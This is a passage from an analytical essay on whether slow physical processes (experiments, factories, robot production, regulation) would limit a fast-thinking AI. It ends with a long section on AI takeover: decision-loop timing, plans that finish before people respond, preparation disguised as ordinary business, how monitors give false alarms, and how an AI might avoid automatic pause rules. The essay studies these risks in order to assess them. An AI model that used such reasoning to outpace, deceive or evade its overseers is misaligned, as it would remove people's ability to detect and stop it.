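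Some automated laboratories now run around the clock, so Yudkowsky's point about closing at night can be tested in practice. If a reaction takes six hours, a laboratory that never closes can run four rounds a day, while one that opens for eight hours can run only one. If cells need 24 hours to grow, both can run one round a day. People are also still involved. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes students who have to sort out the robots' problems.

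Other systems also choose which questions to investigate. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning software to Eve, a robot originally built to look for drugs. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), Eve found open questions about baker's yeast, proposed experiments to answer them and used the results to refine its knowledge.

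A laboratory that works quickly can still misread its results. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products, and that none of the materials was new. The argument about what the laboratory had made continued into 2024.

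## Choosing faster arenas and building faster tools

When thinking can't shorten an experiment, a fast decider can take up work that gives results sooner or build equipment that shortens the wait.

### Where results come back soonest

This ranking of six kinds of work goes by how soon a first result usually comes back. Most of the figures are rough.

| Arena | First result | Result that matters more |
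|---|---|---|
| Finance | Microseconds to seconds: an exchange fills the order | Months or years: the investment pays off |
| Software | Seconds to hours: the program passes its tests | Weeks or months: users have installed it |
| Online persuasion | Minutes to days: people click or reply | Months or years: they vote or spend differently |
| Laboratory work | Hours to weeks: a reaction finishes or cells grow | Years: patients get better |
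| Manufacturing | Weeks to months: an existing factory delivers | Six months to over two years: a new factory opens |
| Legislation | Days to years: a law passes | Years: people and companies have adapted to it |

By the second measure, a trader may have to wait as long as a factory builder to learn whether a company was worth buying.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. It argues that this unevenness needn't hold technology back, since overall progress is an average across fields, and a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine didn't advance.

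That is fair if it doesn't matter which fields advance. But a theorem can't substitute for a drug that a patient needs, and a project that needs both has to wait for the drug, which takes longer.

### Living among digital objects

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that a greatly sped-up mind would prefer to work with digital objects. It could live in virtual reality and earn its living in the information economy, mostly among other fast minds. The guide *Superintelligence 5* sums up Bostrom's two ways of coping with a slow world: being virtual and being very tiny.

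Physical distance would delay communication even between minds in a virtual world. Light is about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind running a million times faster than a person's, a signal sent across the world would seem to take as long as the flight does for a passenger today. Minds that wanted to talk without such delays would have to be near each other, perhaps in the same building.

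Genewein and colleagues point out that the inhabitants of a virtual world would still depend on the physical one for computing power, and would want ever more of it to run more minds and richer simulations. That would require more power plants and more chips, which spend months in a factory. Moving into software therefore works well until the existing computers are full, after which further growth has to wait for physical construction.

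### A body for a fast mind

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates a size for Bostrom's other suggestion, the tiny body. Hanson imagines a society of *ems*, computer emulations of human brains. A body about a millimetre tall would suit an em running a thousand times faster than a person.

It would find a full-sized body maddening. Raising an arm takes about half a second, which would feel like more than eight minutes.

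Smaller limbs can move faster because they are light for their stiffness. *What can we learn from scaling*, a set of notes from the University of Basel, explains this by treating a flexible rod as a collection of springs. Suppose the rod keeps its proportions and has length *L*. Springs side by side make it stiffer, and their number grows with its cross-section, *L*². Springs end to end make it floppier, and their number grows with *L*. The stiffness therefore grows with *L*²/*L*, or simply *L*, while the mass grows with the volume, *L*³. A spring's natural frequency depends on the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so

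frequency ∝ √(*L*/*L*³) = 1/*L*

A limb a thousandth as long as a human's swings a thousand times as fast. Raising it takes half a millisecond, which feels like half a second to a mind running at a thousand times human speed.

The time an object takes to fall doesn't shrink in proportion to the height of the fall. A cup takes about 0.6 seconds to fall from the head height of a person 1.7 metres tall, and about 19 milliseconds from that of an em 1.7 millimetres tall. An em running a thousand times faster than the person would experience those 19 milliseconds as 19 seconds, so Hanson says that gravity would seem weaker to it.

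Real animals don't speed up this way as they get smaller. *How fast do living organisms move* (2015) reports that top speed is roughly proportional to body length, from bacteria to the largest mammals, so a small animal takes about as long to cover its own length as a large one does. The paper attributes this to physical properties that living things share, so machines may be able to move faster for their size. The vibrating parts in a phone's motion sensor, for example, swing thousands of times a second.

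A tiny body would be little use for making furniture, however quick it was. Strength grows with the cross-section of a muscle or motor, so a body a thousandth as tall is about a millionth as strong. If a person can lift 50 kilograms, an em with such a body can lift 50 milligrams, and it would take 20,000 ems to pick up a one-kilogram table leg. They would then carry it across a full-sized factory no faster than a person walks, because they would take a thousand times as many steps each second but each step would be a thousandth as long.

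### What gains in a fast arena can buy

Someone who wants a power plant or a new law can start in a fast arena, but they have to exchange what they gain there for something in a slow one.

Companies can expand faster by buying what already exists than by building from scratch. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), refitting a car plant in the United States can take six to ten months, while building a comparable factory in most Western countries takes more than two years. A rich AI company could therefore save over a year by buying and refitting an old plant, if one were for sale.

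Some fast arenas are also too small to pay for much. Winning every speed race on the world's stock markets would earn about $5 billion a year. An advanced chip factory costs roughly $20 billion, so the winner would have to save about four years of profits or borrow to build one.

Software spreads quickly where the machines are already in place. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. A better control program could reach all of them overnight if their owners agreed to install it. Doubling the number of arms would take new motors, gearboxes and assembly lines.

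A bank robbery shows how a fast gain can be hard to use. In February 2016, hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the money never moved, because bank staff became suspicious of the orders. One $20 million transfer got as far as Sri Lanka, where a bank noticed that the hackers had misspelled "foundation". About $81 million reached the Philippines, and the thieves still had to get it out through casinos. Although they could send the orders with only a computer, they needed people in several countries to turn the transfers into money they could spend.

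*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists legal ways for an early leader to make a temporary advantage last. The leader could sign exclusive deals for rare minerals, buy land for power plants, file huge numbers of patents or shape regulations. An AI could draft 10,000 patent applications in a day, but the US patent office typically takes about two years to decide on one, and a granted patent is valuable only to the extent that courts enforce it. The leader can also lose what its deals secured if a government changes the rules.

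Online persuasion faces a similar delay. A campaign can learn by evening which advertisement got the most clicks, but the voters it persuades can't replace their representatives until the next election. Persuading a minister who has the power to act alone may be much quicker.

### The slow first generation

The other strategy is to speed up the equipment. A fast designer can use today's tools to build better ones, then use those to build the next generation sooner.

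Suppose the first generation takes a time *t*₀ to build, and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. The total for all the generations that will ever follow is

*t*₀ + *t*₀*r* + *t*₀*r*² + … = *t*₀/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *t*₀ is one year, an *r* of 0.5 gives a total of two years and an *r* of 0.9 gives ten.

| Generation | Finished after, if *r* = 0.5 | Finished after, if *r* = 0.9 |
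|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 23 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 33 months |
| 10 | Just under 24 months | 78 months |
| All | 24 months | 120 months |

The first generation takes a year in both columns, because the designer must build it with today's tools. Even if every later generation took no time at all, the total would still be *t*₀. Lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the total from 24 months to about 13.3, but lowering it further can save at most another 1.3 months.

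When *r* is close to 1, later improvements matter more. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from ten years to five.

People have used the same series to argue for runaway growth in computing speed. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a version from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience them. Once the designers are AIs, each doubling also speeds up their work, so the first takes two years, the next one year, then six months, three months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop this at some point, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

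Manufacturing would become a limit well before physics did. An advanced chip already takes about three months to make, so the fourth doubling would leave no time for anything else.

In general, if every generation includes a fixed delay, the total time grows without limit. Suppose the first generation takes a year, including one month for something no tool can shorten, such as an inspection or a sea voyage, and that this month recurs in every generation. With *r* = 0.5 for the rest of the work, ten generations take 32 months instead of 24, and a hundred take more than ten years.

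### Robots that build robots

Forethought uses the phrase *industrial explosion* for a rapid, lasting rise in the growth rate of physical production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled human labour, so that machines can mine materials, make parts, and build more robots, power plants and factories. It estimates from current manufacturing rates that output could then double every few years, or even every few months. The paper expects growth to start fairly gradually because people would have to build the first robots.

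Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, made a more detailed calculation using US government tables. These list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder treated robots and computer chips as two more products the economy has to make, then worked out the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow by reinvesting its output.

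Such an economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because there would be no workers to staff extra factories. If the owners of the automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Running it without fossil fuels would bring the doubling time close to two years.

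Binder assumes that AI can already do any work a person can, but that nothing new is invented and American production methods stay as they were in 2017. Better methods would speed up growth. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots would hardly change the growth rate.

Growth starts much more slowly here too. The world has few capable robots and not enough of the machine tools for making them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Those two doublings fit the tool model with an *r* of 0.5, but later ones don't, because with fixed technology the doubling time levels off instead of shrinking towards zero.

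Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, look more closely at the early years. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories. In 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots. They think that if useful robots caused a rush of demand at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

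At best, new factories in China would take six to nine months to open. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The scarcest part of a humanoid would be the precision gearbox that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current output of these gearboxes, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. Robots that help build robots could explain part of the difference. But Binder's model of the early years divides the economy into only 71 sectors, which is too coarse to show a shortage of one kind of gearbox.

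Some estimates put growth much faster. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks, based on how long factories take to produce their own weight in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
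|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly production of four-legged robots | 5 to 8 months | People run the factories during a surge in demand |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly production of arms, drones and wheeled robots | 10 to 16 months | The same |
| Binder | All physical output | 1 to 2 years | Full automation with 2017 methods |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Industrial output | Years to months | Full automation at current manufacturing rates |
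| Hanson | The em economy | A few weeks | Factories copy themselves as fast as they make their own weight in goods |

The first two rows look fast partly because production starts from a small base. Doubling the output of robot dogs is much easier than doubling the output of every mine, steelworks and power plant at once.

Hanson's assumption seems too generous for current technology. A car plant may turn out its own weight in cars fairly quickly, but a new plant needs presses, furnaces, wiring and a building, which other factories have to make. Builders also usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength, so an economy that doubled every week would have to stop using it for most things. Hanson does expect buildings to go up fast from ready-made units and not to last as long.

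Cleverness can make the fast phase start sooner. If an AI learned ten times as much as people do from each robot it built, it could reach a given level of skill after building a tenth as many robots. That would be a one-time saving of a little over three doublings.

Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do some of the work, such as one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Moving workers this way would help with a shortage of electricians, but it helps less when the remaining task is waiting for a court or a planning committee, because having more people wait doesn't speed up the decision.

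### Persuading governments to hurry

The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could also cut these legal delays by influencing officials. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and expects that share to rise. Officials who rely on AI for advice could loosen the rules, which would allow more AI into industry and government.

A new US power plant now takes roughly five years to get connected and running. If it could skip three of those years, it would be ready 2.5 times as fast, though engineers need part of that time to study the grid.

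Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, that many of the delays exist for safety. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. If an AI had persuaded an official to skip a trial of such a tool, the official would have learned of these failures only after it was used on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI rapidly scale up experiments on people and institutions.

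The survey is weak evidence for the AI Futures Project's claim, because someone can use AI every day to write emails without changing any decisions. An AI would also have to persuade many people, since agencies, courts and neighbours can each hold up a project. But consent can come quickly when enough people want the same thing, as with the pandemic relief law that passed in eight days. If an AI could create that kind of agreement, much of the legal delay would disappear, though the turbine would still not arrive until 2031.

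Binder thinks the builders wouldn't have to persuade everyone, because some government would want the money. If one American state banned the robots, the factories could move to a neighboring state, and if the United States banned them, the factories could move to China. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules.

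Moving works well for a robot factory, which can sell its products anywhere, but it doesn't help someone who needs a power line between two particular American cities or approval to sell a drug to American patients.

### Building with molecules

The most extreme proposal for faster tools is molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes it as building things atom by atom by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. The eventual aim is a kind of 3D printer that could make almost any stable structure. Davidson and MacAskill place it in the third phase of an industrial explosion. In the first phase, AI directs human workers, and in the second, machines build more machines without human workers.

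Molecular manufacturing gets its speed from the scaling rule that made Hanson's ems so small. An arm 100 nanometres long is ten million times shorter than a one-metre arm and could in principle move ten million times as often. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, considered a machine of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms each second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). If every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion of them after ten hours.

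*E. coli* can divide in 20 minutes, which shows that something like Drexler's self-copying machines is possible, but a flask of bacteria runs out of food within a day or so. Drexler's machines would also need a steady supply of the right molecules and energy, and a way to get rid of heat. They would have to be extremely accurate, because if one atom in a million were misplaced, each billion-atom copy would start with 1,000 faults and pass them on.

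Nobody has built such a machine. Researchers would have to design and test the first one with ordinary laboratory equipment, at the speed of ordinary experiments. In the tool model, *r* would then be close to zero, so nearly all of the total would be *t*₀, which nobody can reliably estimate.

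## What a slow world means for a sudden AI takeover

An AI that needed five years to build its first molecular machine could still take power if everyone able to stop it needed six to do so. Amdahl's ceiling limits how much one decider can gain by thinking faster, but the outcome of a takeover also depends on how long the other side takes to respond.

### Boyd's loop

The best-known account of speed in a contest is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the pilot John Boyd drew up in the 1970s. A pilot sees an enemy plane, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out and looks again. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the idea to Boyd's time flying F-86 fighters in the Korean War. Boyd concluded that a pilot who got through the loop faster than an opponent gained a decisive edge.

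Each move changes the situation the other pilot has to understand. If one pilot needs four seconds for a loop and the other needs six, the slower pilot often turns to follow an opponent who has already moved elsewhere. Boyd thought that a side in this position would become confused and eventually panic.

People usually illustrate the loop by comparing the F-86 with the Soviet-built MiG-15. The MiG climbed faster and flew higher, but the F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls made it easier to switch between manoeuvres. These features helped the pilot see and act sooner, which shortened the waiting time, *w*, more than the decision time, *d*. American pilots were also better trained than many of their opponents, so we can't tell from the air battles how much the quicker loop contributed.

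### Counting each side's turns

Suppose people take *d*₁ to decide and *w*₁ to act and see the result, while an AI takes *d*₂ and *w*₂. For each cycle that people complete, the AI completes

(*d*₁ + *w*₁) / (*d*₂ + *w*₂)

The table gives this ratio for a government that takes 30 days to decide and an AI that takes one minute.

| How long both sides wait for each action | AI cycles per human cycle |
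|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 2 |
| 1 day | 31 |
| 1 hour | About 700 |
| 1 minute | About 21,600 |

The AI decides 43,200 times faster than the government in every row. It gets three turns for every two of the government's if each action takes 60 days, and about 700 for every one if each action takes an hour.

The government can narrow the gap by deciding faster. If it decides in three days instead of 30, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.05 when both sides wait 60 days. When both wait an hour, it falls from about 700 to 72, which probably still leaves people far behind.

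The ratio measures the number of chances to act, and some chances are worth more than others. A chess player who could move twice every turn would beat almost anyone, but visiting a seedling 700 times a day would not help a gardener grow better tomatoes.

### Why a faster loop may not win

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) collects the main criticisms of Boyd's idea. Critics call it too simple, hard to test and of little use beyond air combat, for instance in a civil war or a nuclear standoff. Defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, not as a tested theory of victory. On either view, the maxim that the faster loop wins is not an empirically established law.

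Johnson also argues that the popular version leaves out orientation, the part Boyd cared about most. In orientation, people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they see. This affects what they look for as well as what they decide. A pilot who mistakes a decoy for the main attack gains nothing by responding to it sooner.

Vietnam offers some support for this view. American fighters there carried the radar-guided Sparrow missile, which, according to Raska, worked less than 12% of the time. In 1969 the US Navy set up its Top Gun programme to give pilots realistic practice in air combat, and their results improved dramatically. The practice probably also made them faster, because they understood more of what they saw.

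Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, warns that a side can go through its decision loop so fast that it loses track of what its opponent is doing, and would do better to act when it has the greatest advantage. If an AI makes 20 moves before a government responds to the first, it makes the last 19 without knowing that response. Like the bather who keeps turning the tap before the water changes temperature, it may overcorrect because the response to its earlier moves hasn't arrived yet.

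Daniels also cites a 2020 war game by the research organisation RAND in which machines that decided quickly made a crisis escalate faster. The machines were also worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to calm things down. Speed might therefore help an AI win a fight but also make it more likely to start one by mistake.

These criticisms weaken the claim that speed alone wins, but they don't show that a fast AI would be safe. An AI might both react faster than its opponents and understand the situation better. A government can also misread a crisis, and it takes much longer than an AI to discover its mistake.

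### When only one side has to wait

The table of turns assumes that both sides' actions take equally long. If the government still takes 30 days to decide and 60 to act, while each of the AI's actions takes an hour, the AI gets about 2,100 turns for each of the government's. But if the AI has to wait 60 days for each shipment of equipment, and the government can seize a warehouse within a day of deciding to, the government gets about two turns for each of the AI's, even though it still takes a month to decide.

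A slow world therefore protects people only when it delays the AI's plan, since delays in people's response protect the AI. Court hearings, votes and meetings between allies take time, and an AI with a company acting for it could add to the delay by having the company's lawyers appeal against an order to shut down the AI.

To see which delays matter, suppose that a plan needs *n* steps, one after another, and that people notice it after a time *a*. The AI finishes before their response takes effect if

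*n*(*d*₂ + *w*₂) < *a* + *d*₁ + *w*₁

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and people notice it on day 20 unless it is finished by then. After choosing a response, they need ten days to carry it out.

| Time the AI needs for each step | Length of the plan | If people take 30 days to decide | If people take 1 day to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 days | They stop it after 30 steps | They stop it after 15 steps |
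| 1 day | 50 days | It finishes 10 days before they act | They stop it after 31 steps |
| 1 hour | About 2 days | It finishes before they notice | It finishes before they notice |

Faster decisions by people change the outcome only in the middle row. In the other rows, the AI's steps are either slow enough that even a slow government can stop the plan or so quick that even a fast one can't. The calculation also assumes that the response works and that a half-finished plan does no harm.

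Yudkowsky asks when events caused by an AI would start to outpace human reactions, and gives two thresholds. Governments have a great deal of power but take weeks or months to react, while individuals have much less power but can react within minutes or seconds. When events move at a speed between those thresholds, an engineer may be able to respond even though a ministry can't. If each of the AI's steps takes a day, for example, a technician who sees something wrong at a data centre could switch off the machines that afternoon, provided they already had the authority.

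### How a slow process can suddenly become fast

Yudkowsky compares the time an AI would need to build new tools with the delay of certain neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, when fragments of the split atoms broke down. The reaction would have died away without these late neutrons, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. It doubled about every two minutes, which gave Fermi plenty of time to watch the instruments and shut it down.

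If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to give 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster than it did. A small change in the pile could therefore have sped up the reaction enormously.

An AI that needs even one slow ingredient for each round of growth, such as new chips from a factory, resembles Fermi's reactor. If it found a way to do without that ingredient, its growth could speed up abruptly, and the slow years beforehand would be a poor guide to what came next. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would start the reaction, but nobody can yet make that kind of calculation for AI.

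The comparison with a reactor has a weakness, because neutrons all do the same job while an economy needs thousands of different things. An AI that no longer needed new chips might still need electrical transformers.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

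They studied three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. There are more than 12,000 warheads in the world, but people are so numerous and so widely spread that some would probably survive even if all of them went off.
- **Engineered disease.** They couldn't rule this out. Some communities would cut themselves off from the rest of the world, so the AI would also have to find a way to reach the survivors.
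- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** They concluded that industrial gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. Someone would have to manufacture them in enormous quantities and evade international monitoring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this.

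The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of important physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and kept running without people to maintain it.

An AI would need physical systems to cause human extinction, which makes a sudden extinction much less likely. However fast the AI thought, it would have to wait for factories and for a disease to spread, and people would probably have time to notice and respond. Becoming able to survive without human help could take even longer, because the AI would need robots that could run power plants and repair computers, and people would have to build the first ones.

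Extinction is an unusually demanding standard. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The report also recognises that an attacker could combine several methods, which makes its separate verdicts on each method less reassuring. And since the team examined only three routes, its findings are of little help in judging a method that nobody has thought of.

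### Taking control without killing everyone

People who worry about takeover usually fear that humanity will lose control of its future, which could happen long before anyone became extinct, or without extinction ever following. Conquerors have rarely needed to kill most of a population. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people by one count, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch commander surrendered the same day. The country had about nine million people, so the bombing killed roughly one in 8,000. (The German army had already been winning on the ground for four days, so the bombs don't deserve all the credit.)

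Slow processes would not protect people from an AI that nobody could remove from power, because it could wait a century for a factory. If it wanted people dead, the physical obstacles RAND describes would only delay their deaths.

Germany could make its threat because it already had the bombers. To take control, an AI that started with only an internet connection would first have to get weapons or persuade people who had them, and that would involve some of the same waiting.

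*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even if no AI gains it, because disruption caused by AI could be enough. For instance, if faulty AI systems brought down a country's power grid and banks, the government might be unable to govern. An AI wouldn't need RAND's four capabilities to cause that.

### Slow preparation that nobody notices

A plan that takes years gives people more time to discover it. If they have a 1% chance of noticing it each day, a two-day plan has a 98% chance of escaping notice and a 100-day plan has only a 37% chance. But if each step looks so ordinary that the daily chance is 0.1%, the 100-day plan escapes notice 90% of the time.

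An AI could prepare for a takeover in ways that look like ordinary business. It might earn money, win people's trust or become the system that officials rely on for advice. Many companies legally try to do all of these things, so an investigator who saw every step might still have no reason to object.

Human spies have already shown how patient an attacker can be. In September 2019, hackers broke into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. They hid their own code in an update that SolarWinds sent to its customers the following spring. About 18,000 customers installed it, including parts of the US government. Nobody uncovered the operation until December 2020, 15 months after the break-in. If the hackers had rushed, they might have set off more alarms.

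Building an army of robots would be harder to disguise than a software update, because somebody has to supply the steel and electricity. Slow preparation is most dangerous when people would have welcomed each step anyway.

### Noticing is not responding

Even a good alarm can leave people unsure what to do. Suppose a monitoring system catches 99% of takeover attempts and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. If an attempt begins on one day in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one, and an official who shut down a country's computers each time would soon be removed.

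*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with different players, to test how people might respond. The players played senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

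The players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses ruled out others. Many said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. They also pointed out that the government would need information from the private owners of the affected networks.

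In a week, an AI could take 168 one-hour steps but couldn't receive most deliveries of heavy equipment. The researchers chose the one-week period and how far the AI had spread, so the exercise can't show how long a real investigation would take or whether people would lose. It does show that experienced players with the right warning may still lack a plan.

The people in charge may also disagree about when an emergency has begun. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

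*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. None is likely to be reliable, and the first two could do enormous harm to the people they were meant to save. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be far more practical if people acted before the AI had spread.

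Vermeer's two studies are more compatible than they first appear. It may be very hard for an AI to kill everyone and very hard for people to remove an AI from every computer, so the result could be a long struggle rather than a quick victory for either side.

### Do takeover stories skip the hard part?

Some critics complain that takeover stories skim over the work of inventing and building weapons. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A new weapon needs special materials, precise machinery, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. An AI would need all of these too, and would have to get them without anyone interfering.

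The critics also doubt that an AI could easily recruit an army of helpers. Successful leaders have usually inspired loyalty in person. An AI that relied on bribes instead would need bank accounts, which a government could freeze. If it used a human front man, that person might turn against it.

These are good objections to a story in which an AI goes from an internet connection to an unbeatable new weapon in a few weeks. But modern military projects are a poor guide to how fast a weapon could be built, because budgets, politics and safety rules slow them down. In 1940, North American Aviation finished the airframe of the first P-51 Mustang fighter 102 days after signing the contract. It then had to wait for the engine, and the plane first flew 149 days after the signing.

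Another reply is that an AI might need only one technology for which clever thinking can replace most of the testing. If there were five such candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of working out quickly, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. The chances would not be independent if all five needed the same precision machinery, because a delay in getting it would hold up every one of them.

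An AI might also take power without new weapons. It could gain influence over people who already command armies, or give them advice so useful that they stopped questioning it. Many advisers in history have ruled through somebody else, and an AI that had talked with millions of people would have had plenty of practice at persuasion. Gaining such influence could still take years, and rivals would have reasons to expose it.

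The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a sudden takeover. An AI that needed a new weapon would more likely take years than weeks to develop it, though a wartime programme might cut that to months. The argument does much less to rule out a slow takeover, or one that uses existing weapons, money and institutions.

### Deciding before the crisis

People can respond faster by making some decisions in advance. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes armed forces moving from Boyd's loop towards systems that predict and then act. A ship's automatic guns, for example, calculate where an incoming missile will be and fire without human approval at that moment. The commander decides beforehand under what conditions the guns may fire.

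White warns that an enemy could deceive such a system with false signals, and that two automated systems could drive each other into war before their leaders knew a crisis had begun. White cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as an example of machines reacting to one another too fast for people to step in. Automated trading helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes.

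An automatic safeguard also helped to end that crash. A Chicago exchange had programmed its computers to pause trading in a major share-index contract if prices were about to fall too far too fast. The pause lasted five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Nobody had to decide during the crash whether to pause trading, because the exchange had set the rule long before.

White recommends making restraint the automatic response to uncertainty. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a rule that, when an agent does something unexpected, pauses its access to outside computers until a person has reviewed what it did. A false alarm would then delay work by a few hours rather than start a fight. Such a rule can protect only the systems it covers, and a capable AI might learn to avoid triggering it.

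### When slowness protects people

A slow world can prevent a takeover if the AI must take slow steps that people can recognise and stop in time. Building a secret factory for advanced chips, for example, would take years and many skilled people, any of whom could raise the alarm. Only one company in the world makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits.

If people can't see what is happening, or are unwilling to stop it, a slow world only delays the takeover. A country whose hospitals, tax office and power grid all depended on one AI might decide every year that switching it off would be too disruptive. The delay is still useful if people use it to build better monitoring and backup systems, but they may end up in a worse position if they become more dependent on the AI in the meantime.

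Slowness helps the AI when its steps are quick and its opponents' are slow. This is most likely when the AI only has to break things that people must then replace. Malicious software can spread in hours, while a replacement power transformer takes years to arrive. In the Iran war, defenders similarly used up Patriot missiles far faster than factories could replace them.

One plan can also move from the first situation to the last. While the AI waited for the fifty deliveries, people would have fifty chances to ask what the goods were for. If the last delivery completed a machine that could make its own parts, the AI could take its next steps much faster, but a government would still need a month to decide.
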